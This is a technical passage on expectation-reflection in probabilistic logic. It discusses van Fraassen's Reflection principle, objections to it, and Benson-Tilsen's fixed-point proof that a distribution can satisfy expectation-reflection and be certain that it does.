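Suppose a sentence G is true exactly when Pr(G) < p. Probabilistic reflection forces P(G) to equal p. Expectation-reflection is weaker and leaves more freedom, since elementary averaging restricts P(G) only to a range.

Write q for P(G), and assume again that the distribution is certain that its probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Completions in which G is true have a total weight of q, and in these Pr(G) is at least 0 and less than p. The other completions have a total weight of 1 − q, and in these Pr(G) is between p and 1. The average value of Pr(G) is therefore at least (1 − q)p and at most qp + (1 − q). Expectation-reflection requires this average to be q, so

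(1 − q)p ≤ q ≤ qp + (1 − q).

The left-hand inequality rearranges to p ≤ q(1 + p), and the right-hand one to q(2 − p) ≤ 1. Together they give

p/(1 + p) ≤ q ≤ 1/(2 − p).

When p is 1/2, q can be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3. It equals 1/3 if Pr(G) is 0 with probability 1/3 and 1/2 otherwise. It equals 2/3 if Pr(G) is infinitesimally below 1/2 with probability 2/3 and 1 otherwise. It equals 1/2 if Pr(G) is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. This last case needs no infinitesimals, unlike the solution that probabilistic reflection requires.

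The assumption that Pr(G) lies between 0 and 1 matters because without it, q could be 0.9 when p is 1/2. For example, Pr(G) could be 0 with weight 0.9 and 9 with weight 0.1.

These examples show that averaging alone cannot narrow the range for G. Showing that one distribution can satisfy the principle for every quantity at once requires a separate proof.

### Iterated expectations and van Fraassen's principle

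Expectation-reflection looks like a familiar theorem, the law of iterated expectations. Suppose a forecaster will learn overnight whether air pressure is falling or rising, and thinks the two equally likely. The chance of rain is 60% if pressure falls and 20% if it rises. The forecaster's present probability of rain must then be ½ × 60% + ½ × 20% = 40%. In general, the present expectation of X equals the average of the conditional expectations of X over everything one might learn.

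The theorem is about conditional expectations, which the present distribution already determines. It does not imply that the forecaster will believe 60% or 20% tomorrow, or that an expression such as Ex(X) refers to the right number. Something else has to connect a person's conditional probabilities with their opinions about what they believe now or will believe later.

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed such a connection in "Belief and the Will" and called it Reflection. Under this principle, a person's present credence in A, on the supposition that their later credence in A will be r, should be r. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, notes that he and the statistician Michael Goldstein had already proposed a closely related principle about averages in 1978 and 1983.

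Philosophers call several different requirements "reflection", and *In Defense of Reflection* (Huttegger 2013) distinguishes three of them. The table applies these three to someone who thinks they are equally likely to have a credence of 0.2 or 0.6 in rain tomorrow.

| Version | Present credence in A must | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | lie within the range of anticipated future credences | It can be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 |
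| Expectation | equal the average of the anticipated future credences | It must be 0.4 |
| Conditional | be r, on the supposition that the future credence will be r | It must be 0.2 supposing tomorrow's is 0.2, and 0.6 supposing tomorrow's is 0.6 |

The conditional version implies the expectation version, by the same averaging as in the forecaster's calculation. The expectation version implies the range version, because an average lies between the smallest and largest values. Neither converse holds for a single proposition. For example, suppose tomorrow's credence in rain is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, but depends only on the person's mood, so the chance of rain is 0.4 either way. The expectation version holds because the average credence is 0.4, but the conditional version fails because the chance of rain doesn't match either credence.

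Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, shows that the range version implies the conditional version if it applies to expectations of every quantity and people always know their own credences. His proof uses a bet that is called off unless tomorrow's credence in A is exactly x. If it is x, the bet wins 1 − x when A is true and loses x when A is false. Someone whose credence is x expects to gain x(1 − x) − (1 − x)x = 0. Someone with any other credence knows that the bet is off, so also expects to gain 0. Every anticipated expectation is 0, so the range version requires today's expectation to be 0 as well. This is possible only if A has probability x on the supposition that tomorrow's credence will be x, which is the conditional version.

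The proof fails for someone who may be wrong about their own credence, because they cannot tell whether the bet has been called off. So expectation-reflection can hold for every quantity without turning into the conditional version.

### Beliefs about the present

Van Fraassen wrote mainly about future belief, whereas Ex(X) refers to the distribution's present expectation. A person who expects to be drunk or forgetful may have reason to violate reflection about the future. Such reasons do not apply to present beliefs, because there is no second state of mind to distrust.

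Philosophers have often treated the present version as harmless. Van Fraassen uses it to explain what is wrong with thinking "It will rain, and I do not believe that it will", an example that goes back to G. E. Moore. The conditional form of the present version implies that "A is true, and my credence in A is x" has a probability of at most x. Someone who gives this sentence a high probability when x is small is close to the absurdity in Moore's example.

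For G, however, the conditional version fails whenever some exact value of Pr(G) has positive probability. If Pr(G) = r, G is true when r is below p and false otherwise. The conditional version would then require r to be 1 even though it is below p, or 0 even though it is at least p. Expectation-reflection avoids this contradiction, but it does not fully exclude Moore's absurdity. For example, when p is 1/2 and the distribution gives even odds to Pr(G) being 0.3 or 0.7, "G is true, and my probability for G is 0.3" has a probability of 50%.

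Van Fraassen discusses a similar case, in which people are less likely to be modest the more strongly they believe they are. He argues that everyone would then have to consider themselves exactly as likely to be modest as not, and concludes that this concept of modesty is badly constructed. Probabilistic reflection also gives G a probability of 1/2 when p is 1/2. G is harder to dismiss, because it comes from the coding trick and not from a badly chosen concept. Van Fraassen avoids such sentences by fixing in advance which propositions the person has opinions about.

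Spohn shows that if the present conditional version also covers propositions about one's own probabilities, it amounts to being certain of all those probabilities. He finds this acceptable for people. He thinks credences are like pains, in that someone who is not aware of having one does not have it. This is much less plausible for a reasoner whose probabilities are the output of a long calculation, because it can have a definite probability for φ without having worked out what it is.

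### The betting argument

Van Fraassen originally defended Reflection with a Dutch book. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 50% chance that her credence in A will be 0.8 tomorrow, but her current probability for A, conditional on that happening, is only 0.5. She sells a bookie a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if A is true, and the sale is cancelled if her credence tomorrow is not 0.8. She also accepts a bet that wins her 15 cents if her credence becomes 0.8 and loses her 15 cents otherwise.

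If Ann's credence becomes 0.8, she will think 80 cents a fair price for the ticket and buy it back. She loses 30 cents on the ticket and wins 15 on the side bet. If her credence does not become 0.8, she loses 15 cents on the side bet. Either way she is 15 cents poorer, although she thought each transaction fair when she made it. As Huttegger points out, the argument works only if Ann reveals today what odds she will offer tomorrow. If she announces each day's odds only on that day, the bookie cannot plan the bets.

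Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, replies that a sure loss can reveal self-doubt, the suspicion that one's beliefs are or will be incoherent, rather than actual incoherence. To tell the two apart, Briggs checks whether the same bets would lose in every possible world, including worlds where the person has different beliefs and would not have made them. If A and B are mutually exclusive, selling tickets on "A", "B" and "A or B" at prices that do not add up loses in every world. The bets against Ann do not always lose, because she buys the ticket back only if she has the suspect credence. In worlds where she makes only the first two bets, she can come out ahead.

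When applied to present beliefs, the betting argument leads to too strong a requirement. The distribution described earlier has an expectation of 0.4 for X but is certain that its expectation is either 0.2 or 0.6. It would buy for $1 a ticket that pays $1 if its expectation of X is not 0.4, and anyone who knew the true figure could sell it that ticket and keep the dollar. If rationality required avoiding such losses, expectation-reflection would not be enough. The distribution would need exact self-knowledge, which no coherent distribution can have when its language contains G. The loss does not show incoherence by Briggs's test, because the ticket pays in a world where the expectation is 0.2.

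### Sirens, drugs and forgotten dinners

Ulysses knows that the sirens' song will convince him that steering towards the rocks leads to happiness. Reflection seems to require him to believe this already. In an example from David Christensen, a drug makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Under reflection, someone who is certain they will take the drug should apparently be 99% sure now that they can fly.

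Forgetting causes the same trouble without any delusion. William Talbott imagines a person eating spaghetti who expects to forget this meal later and to remember only that they have spaghetti for dinner 10% of the time. Their later credence that they ate spaghetti tonight will be 10%, but their credence now, with the plate in front of them, should be much higher. All three versions of reflection fail here because the range of anticipated credences contains only 10%.

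Van Fraassen replies that people who can still manage their opinions are committed by their integrity to changing their minds only in ways they now endorse, so they cannot simply predict that they will believe something foolish. If they lose that control, what they say no longer expresses genuine opinions, and Reflection does not apply, just as it does not apply after death. He suggests that someone who forgets a meal should later have no definite credence about what they ate that day. By 1995 he had also stopped relying on Dutch book arguments.

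Spohn calls the appeal to a lost self strange, and it seems a lot to accept in order to save the principle. A man who has drunk too much and is confident that he can drive home still has an opinion, and his friends have good reason to worry about it. Van Fraassen admits that there is a slippery slope between such cases and the clearly pathological ones.

Huttegger's more modest claim is that a violation of Reflection shows that a person does not regard their own change of belief as epistemically rational. It does not require them to change what they believe today. On this view, Ulysses violates Reflection because he correctly predicts what the song will do to him, and he can keep his present beliefs.

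Briggs limits the principle to people who are certain that they will update by conditioning on true evidence. For everyone else, Briggs proves a corrected formula. Supposing that your later credence in A will be r, your present credence should be r − D, where D is the amount by which you expect r to exceed what the evidence supports. Suppose a magician can convince anyone that he knows how a fair coin landed, but has only a 90% chance of knowing and otherwise guesses. If he is going to make you certain of heads, the chance of heads is 90% plus half of the remaining 10%, or 95%. Your later credence will be 1, so D is 0.05. The formula is safe because it follows from the probability laws, but it gives no independent reason to trust your later self.

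Spohn holds that a person should defer to whichever of their earlier and later selves they judge to be better informed. Their later self should defer to their earlier one if they have forgotten something, and the reverse if they have learned something.

Other critics reject the principle outright. *The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief* (2008) argues that van Fraassen's verbal and mathematical statements of it are not equivalent and that both are false.

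It is unclear how far this debate applies to mathematics. Spohn restricts his principles to empirical matters and considers the formal sciences a very different topic. Huttegger includes cases in which someone "is just going to think about some topic", which sounds closer to logical uncertainty. But his framework assumes the ordinary probability laws, so theorems have probability 1 before the thinking begins.

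### Is being right on average enough?

Huttegger also defends reflection on grounds of accuracy, showing that minimising expected inaccuracy leads to the conditional version. In the earlier example, a person's credence in rain will be 0.2 or 0.6 depending on mood, while the chance of rain is 40% either way. The expected squared difference between their credence and the truth is 0.28. It would be 0.24 if they planned to have a credence of 0.4 whatever their mood. Judged by their own credences, they should change the plan, although it already satisfies the expectation version. The calculation assumes that changing the estimate does not change the facts, so it does not carry over to G.

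The case for the weaker principle is that it describes a reasoner who admits to errors but knows of no bias in them. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock give the example of Rational Joe. As Briggs recounts, Joe thinks he may misjudge his evidence, but expects to overestimate its weight as much as he underestimates it. If he knew his errors leaned one way, he could correct for that. Briggs warns that people may also expect their errors to cancel merely because they have no idea how they will go wrong, which is little reason to trust their judgment.

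A correct average is enough for some uses but not others. Suppose an agent's expectation of X is 0.4, but the agent thinks its expectation is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. It is deciding whether to let an exact copy of itself act on its behalf. If the copy will bid its expectation of X, the agent predicts an average bid of 0.4, which is what the copy will bid. If the copy will act only when its expectation is above 0.5, the agent predicts that it will act with probability 1/2, but it never will.

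## Can a distribution be expectation-reflective and certain that it is?

A distribution that satisfies probabilistic reflection must give probability 0 to the general statement that it does. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* notes that this result ended a plan to let a system strengthen its trust in its own reflection principle by repeated conditioning. Paul Christiano then asked whether a coherent distribution could satisfy some weaker notion of reflection and also give high probability to the statement that it does. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* lists this as an open question.

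One option is to keep intervals and allow a fixed tolerance ε, this time in a single claim about all sentences and intervals. Christiano argued that this also fails when ε is small enough, as recalled in the discussion under the impossibility result, but the discussion contains only a sketch of the argument and a suggestion that someone check it.

In December 2015 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, later a co-author of the logical induction paper, proved that some coherent distribution satisfies expectation-reflection for a large class of quantities and assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. Like the 2013 proof for probabilistic reflection, his proof uses Kakutani's theorem, but it requires a new idea to show that the sets in the correspondence are never empty.

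### Expectations in place of probabilities

Benson-Tilsen works with expectations directly, so a statement about reflection needs only the symbol Ex instead of a long formula about probabilities. A bounded variable X of a theory A is a formula that defines a quantity in A and for which A proves rational upper and lower bounds. A's bound on X is the intersection of all the closed intervals that A proves X lies in. Without such bounds, a completion of A could contain "X > 1", "X > 2" and so on for every whole number, and then no real number could be the value of X.

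An expectation over A is a function F that assigns a real number F(X) to every bounded variable X and meets two conditions:

- F(X) lies within A's bound on X;
- F(X + Y) = F(X) + F(Y).

These conditions have the same consequences as coherence. Suppose A proves that X and Y are equal. Then A's bound on X − Y is the single point 0, so F(X − Y) = 0, and additivity gives F(X) = F(Y). The probability of a sentence is again the expectation of its indicator, which is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A theorem's indicator has the bound [1, 1], so the theorem has probability 1. If two sentences are mutually exclusive, the indicator of "one or the other" is provably the sum of their indicators, so their probabilities add.

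We can also get an expectation from a coherent distribution. Each completion gives X a value, the least upper bound of the rational numbers q for which the completion contains "X > q". This ignores infinitesimals, so a quantity infinitesimally below 0.6 has the value 0.6. The expectation of X is the average of these values over the completions, weighted by the distribution.

The two translations undo each other. Suppose X lies between 0 and 1, and we divide this range into n equal strips. We multiply the lower end of each strip by the probability that X falls in it, then add the results. The sum is at most F(X) and falls short of it by at most 1/n. It is also at most the average of X over completions, and falls short of that by at most 1/n, because the average gives the strips the same probabilities. F(X) and the average therefore differ by at most 1/n for every n, so they are equal. Proving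 that a suitable expectation exists is thus the same as proving that a suitable distribution exists.

The proof also needs pseudo-expectations, which are additive like expectations but can take values outside the proved bounds. If X has the bound [a, b] and its formula has code number c, a pseudo-expectation may give X any value from a − (b − a)2ᶜ to b + (b − a)2ᶜ. For a variable with code number 1 and the bound [0, 1], this range runs from −2 to 3. It includes values such as 2.5 that no weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1 can equal, so pseudo-expectations do not in general come from distributions. The proof uses them only as possible meanings of the symbol Ex.

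### A theory that says little about its own symbol

Expectation-reflection involves the expectation of Ex(X), so Ex(X) has to be a bounded variable whenever X is. Benson-Tilsen does not add an axiom that Ex(X) lies within the bound on X, because the proof will need completions where Ex(X) falls outside that bound. The theory imposes only the looser limits that define pseudo-expectations.

He builds the theory in stages. The first, T₀, is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus the symbol Ex and an axiom that Ex assigns real numbers to some code numbers and is additive wherever it is defined. T₁ adds the statement that whenever T₀ proves that a variable lies between a and b, Ex assigns that variable a value within the loose limits. T₂ adds the same statement about what T₁ proves, and so on. The base theory T is the union of all the stages.

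For example, let X have code 1 and the bound [0, 1] in T₀. Then T₁ proves that Ex(X) lies between −2 and 3, so Ex(X) is a bounded variable of T₁. Suppose Ex(X) has code 7. Its range is 5 wide and 5 × 2⁷ = 640, so T₂ proves that Ex(Ex(X)) lies between −642 and 643. The limits soon become enormous, but the proof only requires that they exist. Any proof in T uses finitely many axioms, so it is also a proof in some stage Tₙ. If it bounds a variable, then Tₙ₊₁ bounds that variable's expectation.

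This makes T stronger than ZFC. If T₀ were inconsistent, it would prove both that X is exactly 0 and that X is exactly 1. The loose limits around a single point are just that point, so Ex(X) would have to be both 0 and 1. This argument can be formalized in T₁, so T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent. Each later stage likewise proves the consistency of the one before.

All of T's axioms are true in the ordinary universe of sets when Ex stands for any pseudo-expectation over T. The proof is by induction on the stages. T₀ requires only additivity, which pseudo-expectations have. If the axioms of Tₙ are true in this interpretation, then Tₙ is consistent and has well-defined bounds, and the axiom that Tₙ₊₁ adds requires only that Ex stay within loose limits around those bounds. Any pseudo-expectation over T stays within these limits because later stages can only narrow the bounds.

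The argument requires T₀ to prove no false sentences of arithmetic. Suppose T₀ were consistent but proved the false sentence "T₀ is inconsistent". T₁ would then prove that some number codes a T₀ proof that X = 0, and that another codes a T₀ proof that X = 1. No such proofs exist, but T₁ would still place contradictory limits on Ex(X). Benson-Tilsen thinks that replacing the one general statement about all proofs with a separate axiom for each actual proof would avoid the problem.

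### Reflective expectations exist

Let refl be the following sentence in the language of T:

For every X on which Ex is defined, Ex is also defined on Ex(X), and Ex(Ex(X)) = Ex(X).

An expectation F over T is reflective if F(Ex(X)) = F(X) for every bounded variable X. This is the same as saying that refl is true when Ex stands for F.

For any pseudo-expectation J, let the completion for J be the set of all sentences that are true when Ex stands for J. This set is a completion of T in which Ex(X) = J(X). An expectation that puts all its weight on this completion is certain that Ex behaves like J.

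With these completions, Kakutani's theorem shows that reflective expectations exist. The set of all expectations over T is compact and convex for the same reasons as the space of coherent distributions. Map each F to the set of expectations G for which G(Ex(X)) = F(X) for every X. (G now names an expectation, not a sentence.) This set is non-empty because it includes the expectation with all its weight on the completion for F. It is also convex, and the map's graph is closed, because the condition consists of equations between single values. Some G therefore belongs to its own set, so G(Ex(X)) = G(X) for every X.

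The theorem is needed because no single completion of this kind is reflective. Each one fixes the exact value of every Ex(X), so a reflective one would have exact self-knowledge. The self-referential sentence from earlier, here called L, rules this out because it is true exactly when Pr(L) < p. A reflective expectation therefore has to spread its weight over several completions or use completions that contain infinitesimals.

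### Asking for certainty

It is tempting to require also that G give refl probability 1, and then to apply Kakutani's theorem again. This fails for any F that is not reflective. Suppose that G(Ex(X)) = F(X) for every X and that G is certain of refl. Then:

F(Ex(X)) = G(Ex(Ex(X))) = G(Ex(X)) = F(X).

The first step applies the condition on G to the variable Ex(X). The second holds because G is certain that Ex(Ex(X)) and Ex(X) are equal, and the third applies the condition to X. So F would have to be reflective. If F is not reflective, the set of G that meet both requirements is empty, which Kakutani's theorem does not allow.

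Restricting the search to reflective expectations does not help either. If G is reflective and expects Ex to behave like F, then G(X) = G(Ex(X)) = F(X) for every X, so G = F. The correspondence could then send F only to itself, and only if F were already certain of refl, but we are still trying to prove that such an F can exist.

Benson-Tilsen solves this by demanding less certainty the further F is from being reflective. He measures the distance between two expectations by taking the difference between their values for each variable, dividing it by the width of the variable's bound and by 2ᶜ, where c is the variable's code, and adding up the results. (He leaves out variables whose bound is a single point.) The difference is never more than the width, so a variable with code c contributes at most 1/2ᶜ, and if the codes start from 1 the total is at most 1. Let d be the distance from F to the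 nearest reflective expectation, which exists because the set of reflective expectations is compact.

He then says that G reflects F when two conditions hold:

- G(Ex(X)) = F(X) for every bounded variable X;
- G gives refl a probability of at least 1 − d.

If some G reflects itself, it is a fixed point of this correspondence, and the first condition makes it reflective. Its distance from the reflective set is then 0, so the second condition requires it to assign refl probability 1. G is therefore both reflective and certain that it is reflective.

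Most of the requirements of Kakutani's theorem are easy to check. For a fixed F, any weighted average of distributions G that meet both conditions also meets them, because one condition fixes some of G's values and the other sets a minimum for one of them. The graph is closed because d changes continuously with F. If F₁, F₂, … converge to F, G₁, G₂, … converge to G, and each Gₙ reflects Fₙ, then the minimum probability required of Gₙ approaches the minimum required of G, so G reflects F. The remaining requirement is that every F has at least one G that reflects it.

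### Mixing two beliefs about oneself

When F is reflective, the expectation that puts all its weight on the completion for F suffices. Under this expectation, Ex behaves like F, and refl has probability 1 because it is true in that completion.

Any other F has a nearest reflective expectation, H. The completion for H satisfies refl, but gives Ex the values of H instead of those of F. Benson-Tilsen corrects this by mixing in a small amount of another completion whose errors cancel the difference between H and F.

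Let X have code 1 and the bound [0, 1], and suppose that F(X) = 0.6 and H(X) = 0.5. Treat X as the only variable on which F and H differ. The distance between them is then 0.1/2 = 0.05, so G must give refl a probability of at least 0.95. Put a weight of 0.95 on the completion for H, where refl is true. The remaining 0.05 goes to the completion for some J, chosen so that the average value of Ex(X) is 0.6:

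0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × J(X) = 0.6.

The solution is J(X) = 0.5 + 0.1/0.05 = 2.5. Since X lies between 0 and 1, no expectation can assign it 2.5, but a pseudo-expectation can assign it any value up to 3. T therefore allows a completion in which Ex(X) is 2.5. Under the mixture G, the expected value of Ex(X) is 0.475 + 0.125 = 0.6, as required. G assigns 95% probability to Ex being reflective and 5% to a case in which its own expectation of X is higher than X can be.

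Moving F closer to H does not make J more extreme. If F(X) were 0.51, the distance would be 0.005, and J(X) would be 0.5 + 0.01/0.005, which is again 2.5. Only J's weight would shrink, from 5% to 0.5%. A higher code does make J more extreme. If X had code 10, the distance for F(X) = 0.6 would be 0.1/1,024, and J(X) would be 1,024.5, just under that code's limit of 1,025. Benson-Tilsen chose the loose limits to match the distance.

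In general, the balancing function is

J(X) = H(X) + (F(X) − H(X))/d.

Substituting this into the mixture gives (1 − d)H(X) + dJ(X) = F(X) for every X, so a single J balances all the variables at once. J is additive because F and H are. It also stays within the loose limits. If X has the bound [a, b] and code c, it contributes |F(X) − H(X)|/((b − a)2ᶜ) to the distance, and d is at least this large. So J(X) differs from H(X) by |F(X) − H(X)|/d, which is at most (b − a)2ᶜ. Since H(X) lies between a and b, J(X) is within the limits.

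The one-variable example is a simplification, because two expectations that differ on X must also differ on 1 − X, X + X and many other variables. These extra differences increase d, which brings J(X) closer to H(X) and makes the balancing easier.

Every F now has some G that reflects it, so Kakutani's theorem gives the fixed point. The mixture is only a step in the argument, because at the fixed point d is 0 and the absurd completions that compensated for F's errors are no longer needed.

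### Why intervals cannot be balanced

Such a mixture cannot satisfy probabilistic reflection. If F gives a sentence probability 0.6, a distribution that reflects F must be certain that Pr assigns the sentence a value between 0.59 and 0.61. A distribution with 95% of its weight on 0.5 and 5% on 2.5 has an average of 0.6, but it gives probability 0 to the value being in that range.

A distribution that reflects F must put all its weight on completions in which Pr agrees with F up to infinitesimals, so any failure of reflection in F recurs in all of them. For example, suppose F gives φ probability 0.6 but gives "0.5 < Pr(φ) < 0.7" only 0.8. The distribution must then be certain that Pr(φ) is close to 0.6 and that Pr gives "0.5 < Pr(φ) < 0.7" about 0.8, so it is certain that Pr violates probabilistic reflection. If F fails reflection, the probability of inner reflection is 0 however close F is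 to a distribution that satisfies it, so this probability cannot rise gradually as F improves.

Averages avoid this because the expectations that reflect F may disagree with F in every single completion.

### Certainty about coherence and other facts

The same proof works for any sentence θ that is true whenever Ex stands for a reflective expectation. Such a θ is true in the completion for H, because H is reflective. The mixture therefore assigns θ probability at least 1 − d, and we can add this as another condition on G. The fixed point is then certain of θ.

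Benson-Tilsen's example is the sentence "Ex is an expectation over T", the counterpart of inner coherence. The original theorem does not provide this, because T allows Ex to take values far outside the proved bounds. With the extension, the distribution is certain that its expectations are additive and within bounds, and in particular that its probabilities lie between 0 and 1. He also expects the whole argument to work with a symbol for probabilities instead of Ex, if the base theory can prove the two descriptions equivalent.

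The sentence θ need not mention Ex. For example, if "ZFC is consistent" is true, it is true whatever Ex stands for.

If the distribution is certain that it is coherent, it also satisfies the assumption used earlier to calculate bounds for L, the sentence that is true exactly when Pr(L) < p. So for p = 1/2, its probability for L must lie between 1/3 and 2/3.

More certainty would narrow the range. Suppose the distribution were also certain that Pr meets all the conditions used in that calculation, including certainty that its probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The calculation would then apply inside each completion, so Pr(L) would lie between 1/3 and 2/3 in all of them. Let q be the probability of L. In the completions where L is true, with total weight q, Pr(L) is at least 1/3 and below 1/2. In the others it is between 1/2 and 2/3. The average of Pr(L) must be q, so

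q/3 + (1 − q)/2 ≤ q ≤ q/2 + 2(1 − q)/3,

which puts q between 3/7 and 4/7. One more level gives 7/15 to 8/15, and further levels bring q as close as we like to 1/2, the value that probabilistic reflection requires. So a reasoner with expectation-reflection and unlimited layers of certainty about it would treat this sentence just as the stronger principle demands.

The theorem does not supply these further layers. Its extension covers only statements that are true of all reflective expectations, and being certain of refl is not one of them. A small change to the proof even gives a reflective distribution that is certain it is not reflective. The change replaces the second condition with the requirement that G give refl probability 0. If F is not reflective, the completion for F satisfies this, because refl is false there. If F is reflective, G can put half its weight on the completion for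 K and half on the completion for 2F − K, where K is any expectation that is not reflective. The average of K and 2F − K is F, so G still expects Ex to behave like F. The function 2F − K is within the loose limits, because it differs from F by no more than K does. It is not reflective either, because its errors are those of K with the opposite sign. Kakutani's theorem again gives a fixed point.

That distribution satisfies expectation-reflection for every bounded variable but assigns probability 0 to the statement that it does. A distribution can therefore be expectation-reflective without being certain that it is. A designer who wants an agent to know that it is reflective has to require this separately, and Benson-Tilsen's theorem shows that the requirement is consistent.

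### What an agent could do with it

Benson-Tilsen suggests the result may help with self-verification, since an agent could have a reflective property and also believe that it and similar agents have it. For example, an agent that might leave tomorrow's decisions to an exact copy can now be certain of a general principle about the copy's opinions and apply it to questions that have not come up yet.

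The principle is weaker than probabilistic reflection, however. From it, the agent can conclude that the copy's expectation of its own expectation of X will equal its expectation of X, but not how far either is from X. To know whether the copy's estimates are accurate, the agent needs evidence about the copy's reasoning, which this theorem does not address.

### How secure is the result?

Benson-Tilsen described the proof as not yet vetted. Sam Eisenstat, who contributed the definition of expectations over a theory, had found a significant gap in an earlier version. No check or correction seems to have been published since. The 2016 work by Garrabrant and colleagues does not confirm the existence proof, because its theorems about iterated expectations concern approximate equality over time for a different kind of reasoner.

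The argument is short enough to check by hand. The mixing step is elementary algebra, and the conditions on the correspondence are equations and inequalities that pass to limits. The riskiest claim is that T remains true under every pseudo-expectation. If some stage proved a tighter limit on Ex, the whole construction would fail, but the proof by stages seems to rule this out. At one point the write-up places G among the expectations over T₀ where the theorem needs one over T, but the construction that follows does produce an expectation over T. The argument still needs review by a logician who is looking for mistakes.

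The proof also assumes that ZFC holds in a standard universe of sets. This assumption is stronger than the consistency of ZFC, and ZFC cannot prove it, but many set theorists accept it.

Even if the proof is correct, it shows only that a fixed point exists, as the 2013 proof did, and gives no way to find the distribution. No algorithm can compute a distribution that is coherent over a theory containing arithmetic. Ex is a new symbol with very few axioms, not a formula for calculating an expectation. Whether a formula could both define such a distribution and serve as the distribution's symbol for itself is a separate problem.

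Benson-Tilsen also left open exactly which quantities the principle covers. Formally, it covers the bounded variables of T, but it isn't always obvious whether a quantity that depends on the distribution's own expectations is one of them. He gives a sufficient condition, which is that the quantity depends only on Ex's values for the bounded variables of some single stage Tₙ, and is well defined and stays within fixed limits for every pseudo-expectation over Tₙ.

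For example, if X has code 1 and the bound [0, 1], T proves that Ex(X) lies between −2 and 3. A payoff equal to the square of Ex(X) then lies between 0 and 9, so the principle covers it. The principle can also cover a quantity that depends on infinitely many opinions, such as the sum of the probabilities of all sentences, each multiplied by 4⁻ᶜ, where c is the code of the sentence's indicator. T can prove that this sum is bounded because every indicator is already a bounded variable of T₀ and the loose limits on its expectation grow only like 2ᶜ.

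The theorem does not cover the code of the first sentence to which Pr gives a negative probability (or 0 if there is no such sentence), even if the distribution is certain that this value is 0. The value is always 0 for a coherent distribution, but T allows Pr to be incoherent, and the first negative probability could come arbitrarily late in the list of sentences. T therefore proves no upper limit on the value. Capping it at 100 would make it a bounded variable.

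The discussion under *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* suggests that a more natural target is all quantities that depend continuously on the distribution's expectations. A quantity depends continuously on them if finitely many of them, each known to limited precision, are enough to estimate it as closely as one likes. The sum over all sentences depends on Ex in this way. A quantity that jumps from 0 to 1 when Ex(X) passes 0.5 does not, but Benson-Tilsen's theorem still covers it because it is always 0 or 1 and is therefore a bounded variable.

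## Can expectation-reflection be combined with definability, open-mindedness and learning from proofs?

Benson-Tilsen took his existence proof as a sign that expectation-reflection might be compatible with other requirements. Whether it is depends on which requirement we add, and sometimes on whether the distribution must also be certain that it is reflective. In the table, T is his base theory, Ex stands for the distribution's own expectations, and refl is the sentence stating that Ex is reflective.

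| Added requirement | Expectation-reflection alone | With certainty of refl |
|---|---|---|
| Limit-computable probabilities, with Ex as a separate symbol | Proved | Proved |
| A formula defining the distribution in place of the separate symbol | Proved for probabilities of sentences | No known result |
| Positive probability for every sentence consistent with T | Proved | Refuted |
| Positive probability for every sentence consistent with T and refl | Proved | Proved |
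| Gaifman condition and arithmetical definability | Refuted | Refuted |
| Gaifman condition without definability | Refuted if the distribution is certain of its own coherence; otherwise no known result | The same |
| Learning from proofs by conditioning | No known result | No known result |

The positive results about T depend on Benson-Tilsen's construction, which no one has yet independently checked. Some of them also need short arguments that are not in his write-up.

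### Finding the probabilities in the limit

No algorithm can compute a coherent distribution over a theory containing arithmetic, so limit-computability is the most we can ask for. Benson-Tilsen proves only that a suitable distribution exists, but if one exists, a method like Lindenbaum's can find one in the limit.

We can write every condition on the distribution as a list of linear inequalities, each involving finitely many probabilities. Theorems have probability 1, refl has probability 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences add. Expectation-reflection can also be written this way. If we again divide a quantity's range into k strips, a finite sum gives its expectation to within the width of one strip. The principle for X then becomes a list of claims, one for each k, that two finite sums differ by at most a known amount.

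The algorithm starts with the range from 0 to 1 for each sentence's probability. It picks a sentence, guesses that the probability lies in the lower half of its current range, and switches to the upper half if the inequalities rule that out. It keeps returning to each sentence, so every range shrinks to a point. By compactness, if no distribution within the current ranges satisfies the whole list of inequalities, then none satisfies some finite part of it, and an algorithm can check finitely many linear inequalities. Each guess therefore changes at most once after the earlier guesses have settled.

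### Reflecting on one's own definition

In that distribution, Ex is still a bare symbol, with nothing connecting it to the algorithm that finds the probabilities. An agent that examined its own source code would want Ex or Pr to abbreviate a formula describing that code. Benson-Tilsen and Sam Eisenstat did this for probabilistic reflection in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*.

The obstacle is the non-emptiness condition in Kakutani's theorem. If the theory proves that the formula gives some sentence a probability of 0.3, then Pr cannot match a distribution that gives that sentence 0.7 in any completion of the theory.

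Their solution is to choose a formula about which the theory can prove very little. It describes a procedure with two steps:

- Search for a proof that Pr does not have some finite list of values, each specified to within an interval. If the search finds one, output values that fit the list.
- If no such proof exists, output a distribution that satisfies probabilistic reflection for this formula.

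Suppose the theory proved that the probability of "0=0" is not between 0.2 and 0.3. The search would find this proof, and the procedure would output a value in that range, such as 0.25. The theory could check this finite search and prove that the probability was 0.25, so it would contradict itself. A consistent theory therefore has no such proof, and the search never succeeds. Modal decision theory, which studies agents that act on proofs about themselves, uses a similar trick. The agent takes any action that it proves it will not take, which prevents such proofs from existing.

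Since the theory cannot rule out any finite list of values, the completions that Kakutani's theorem needs exist by compactness. The theorem then gives a suitable distribution for the second step. To find it in the limit, the procedure applies Lindenbaum's method to sentences describing a hypothetical distribution, then reads the probabilities from the accepted sentences, ignoring infinitesimals. An algorithm can likewise guess that the first search will fail, and correct itself if the search succeeds.

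The resulting distribution satisfies probabilistic reflection, so its average value for Pr(φ) is P(φ). This proves that definability and expectation-reflection are compatible for probabilities of sentences. Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat only conjecture that they are compatible for expectations of other quantities.

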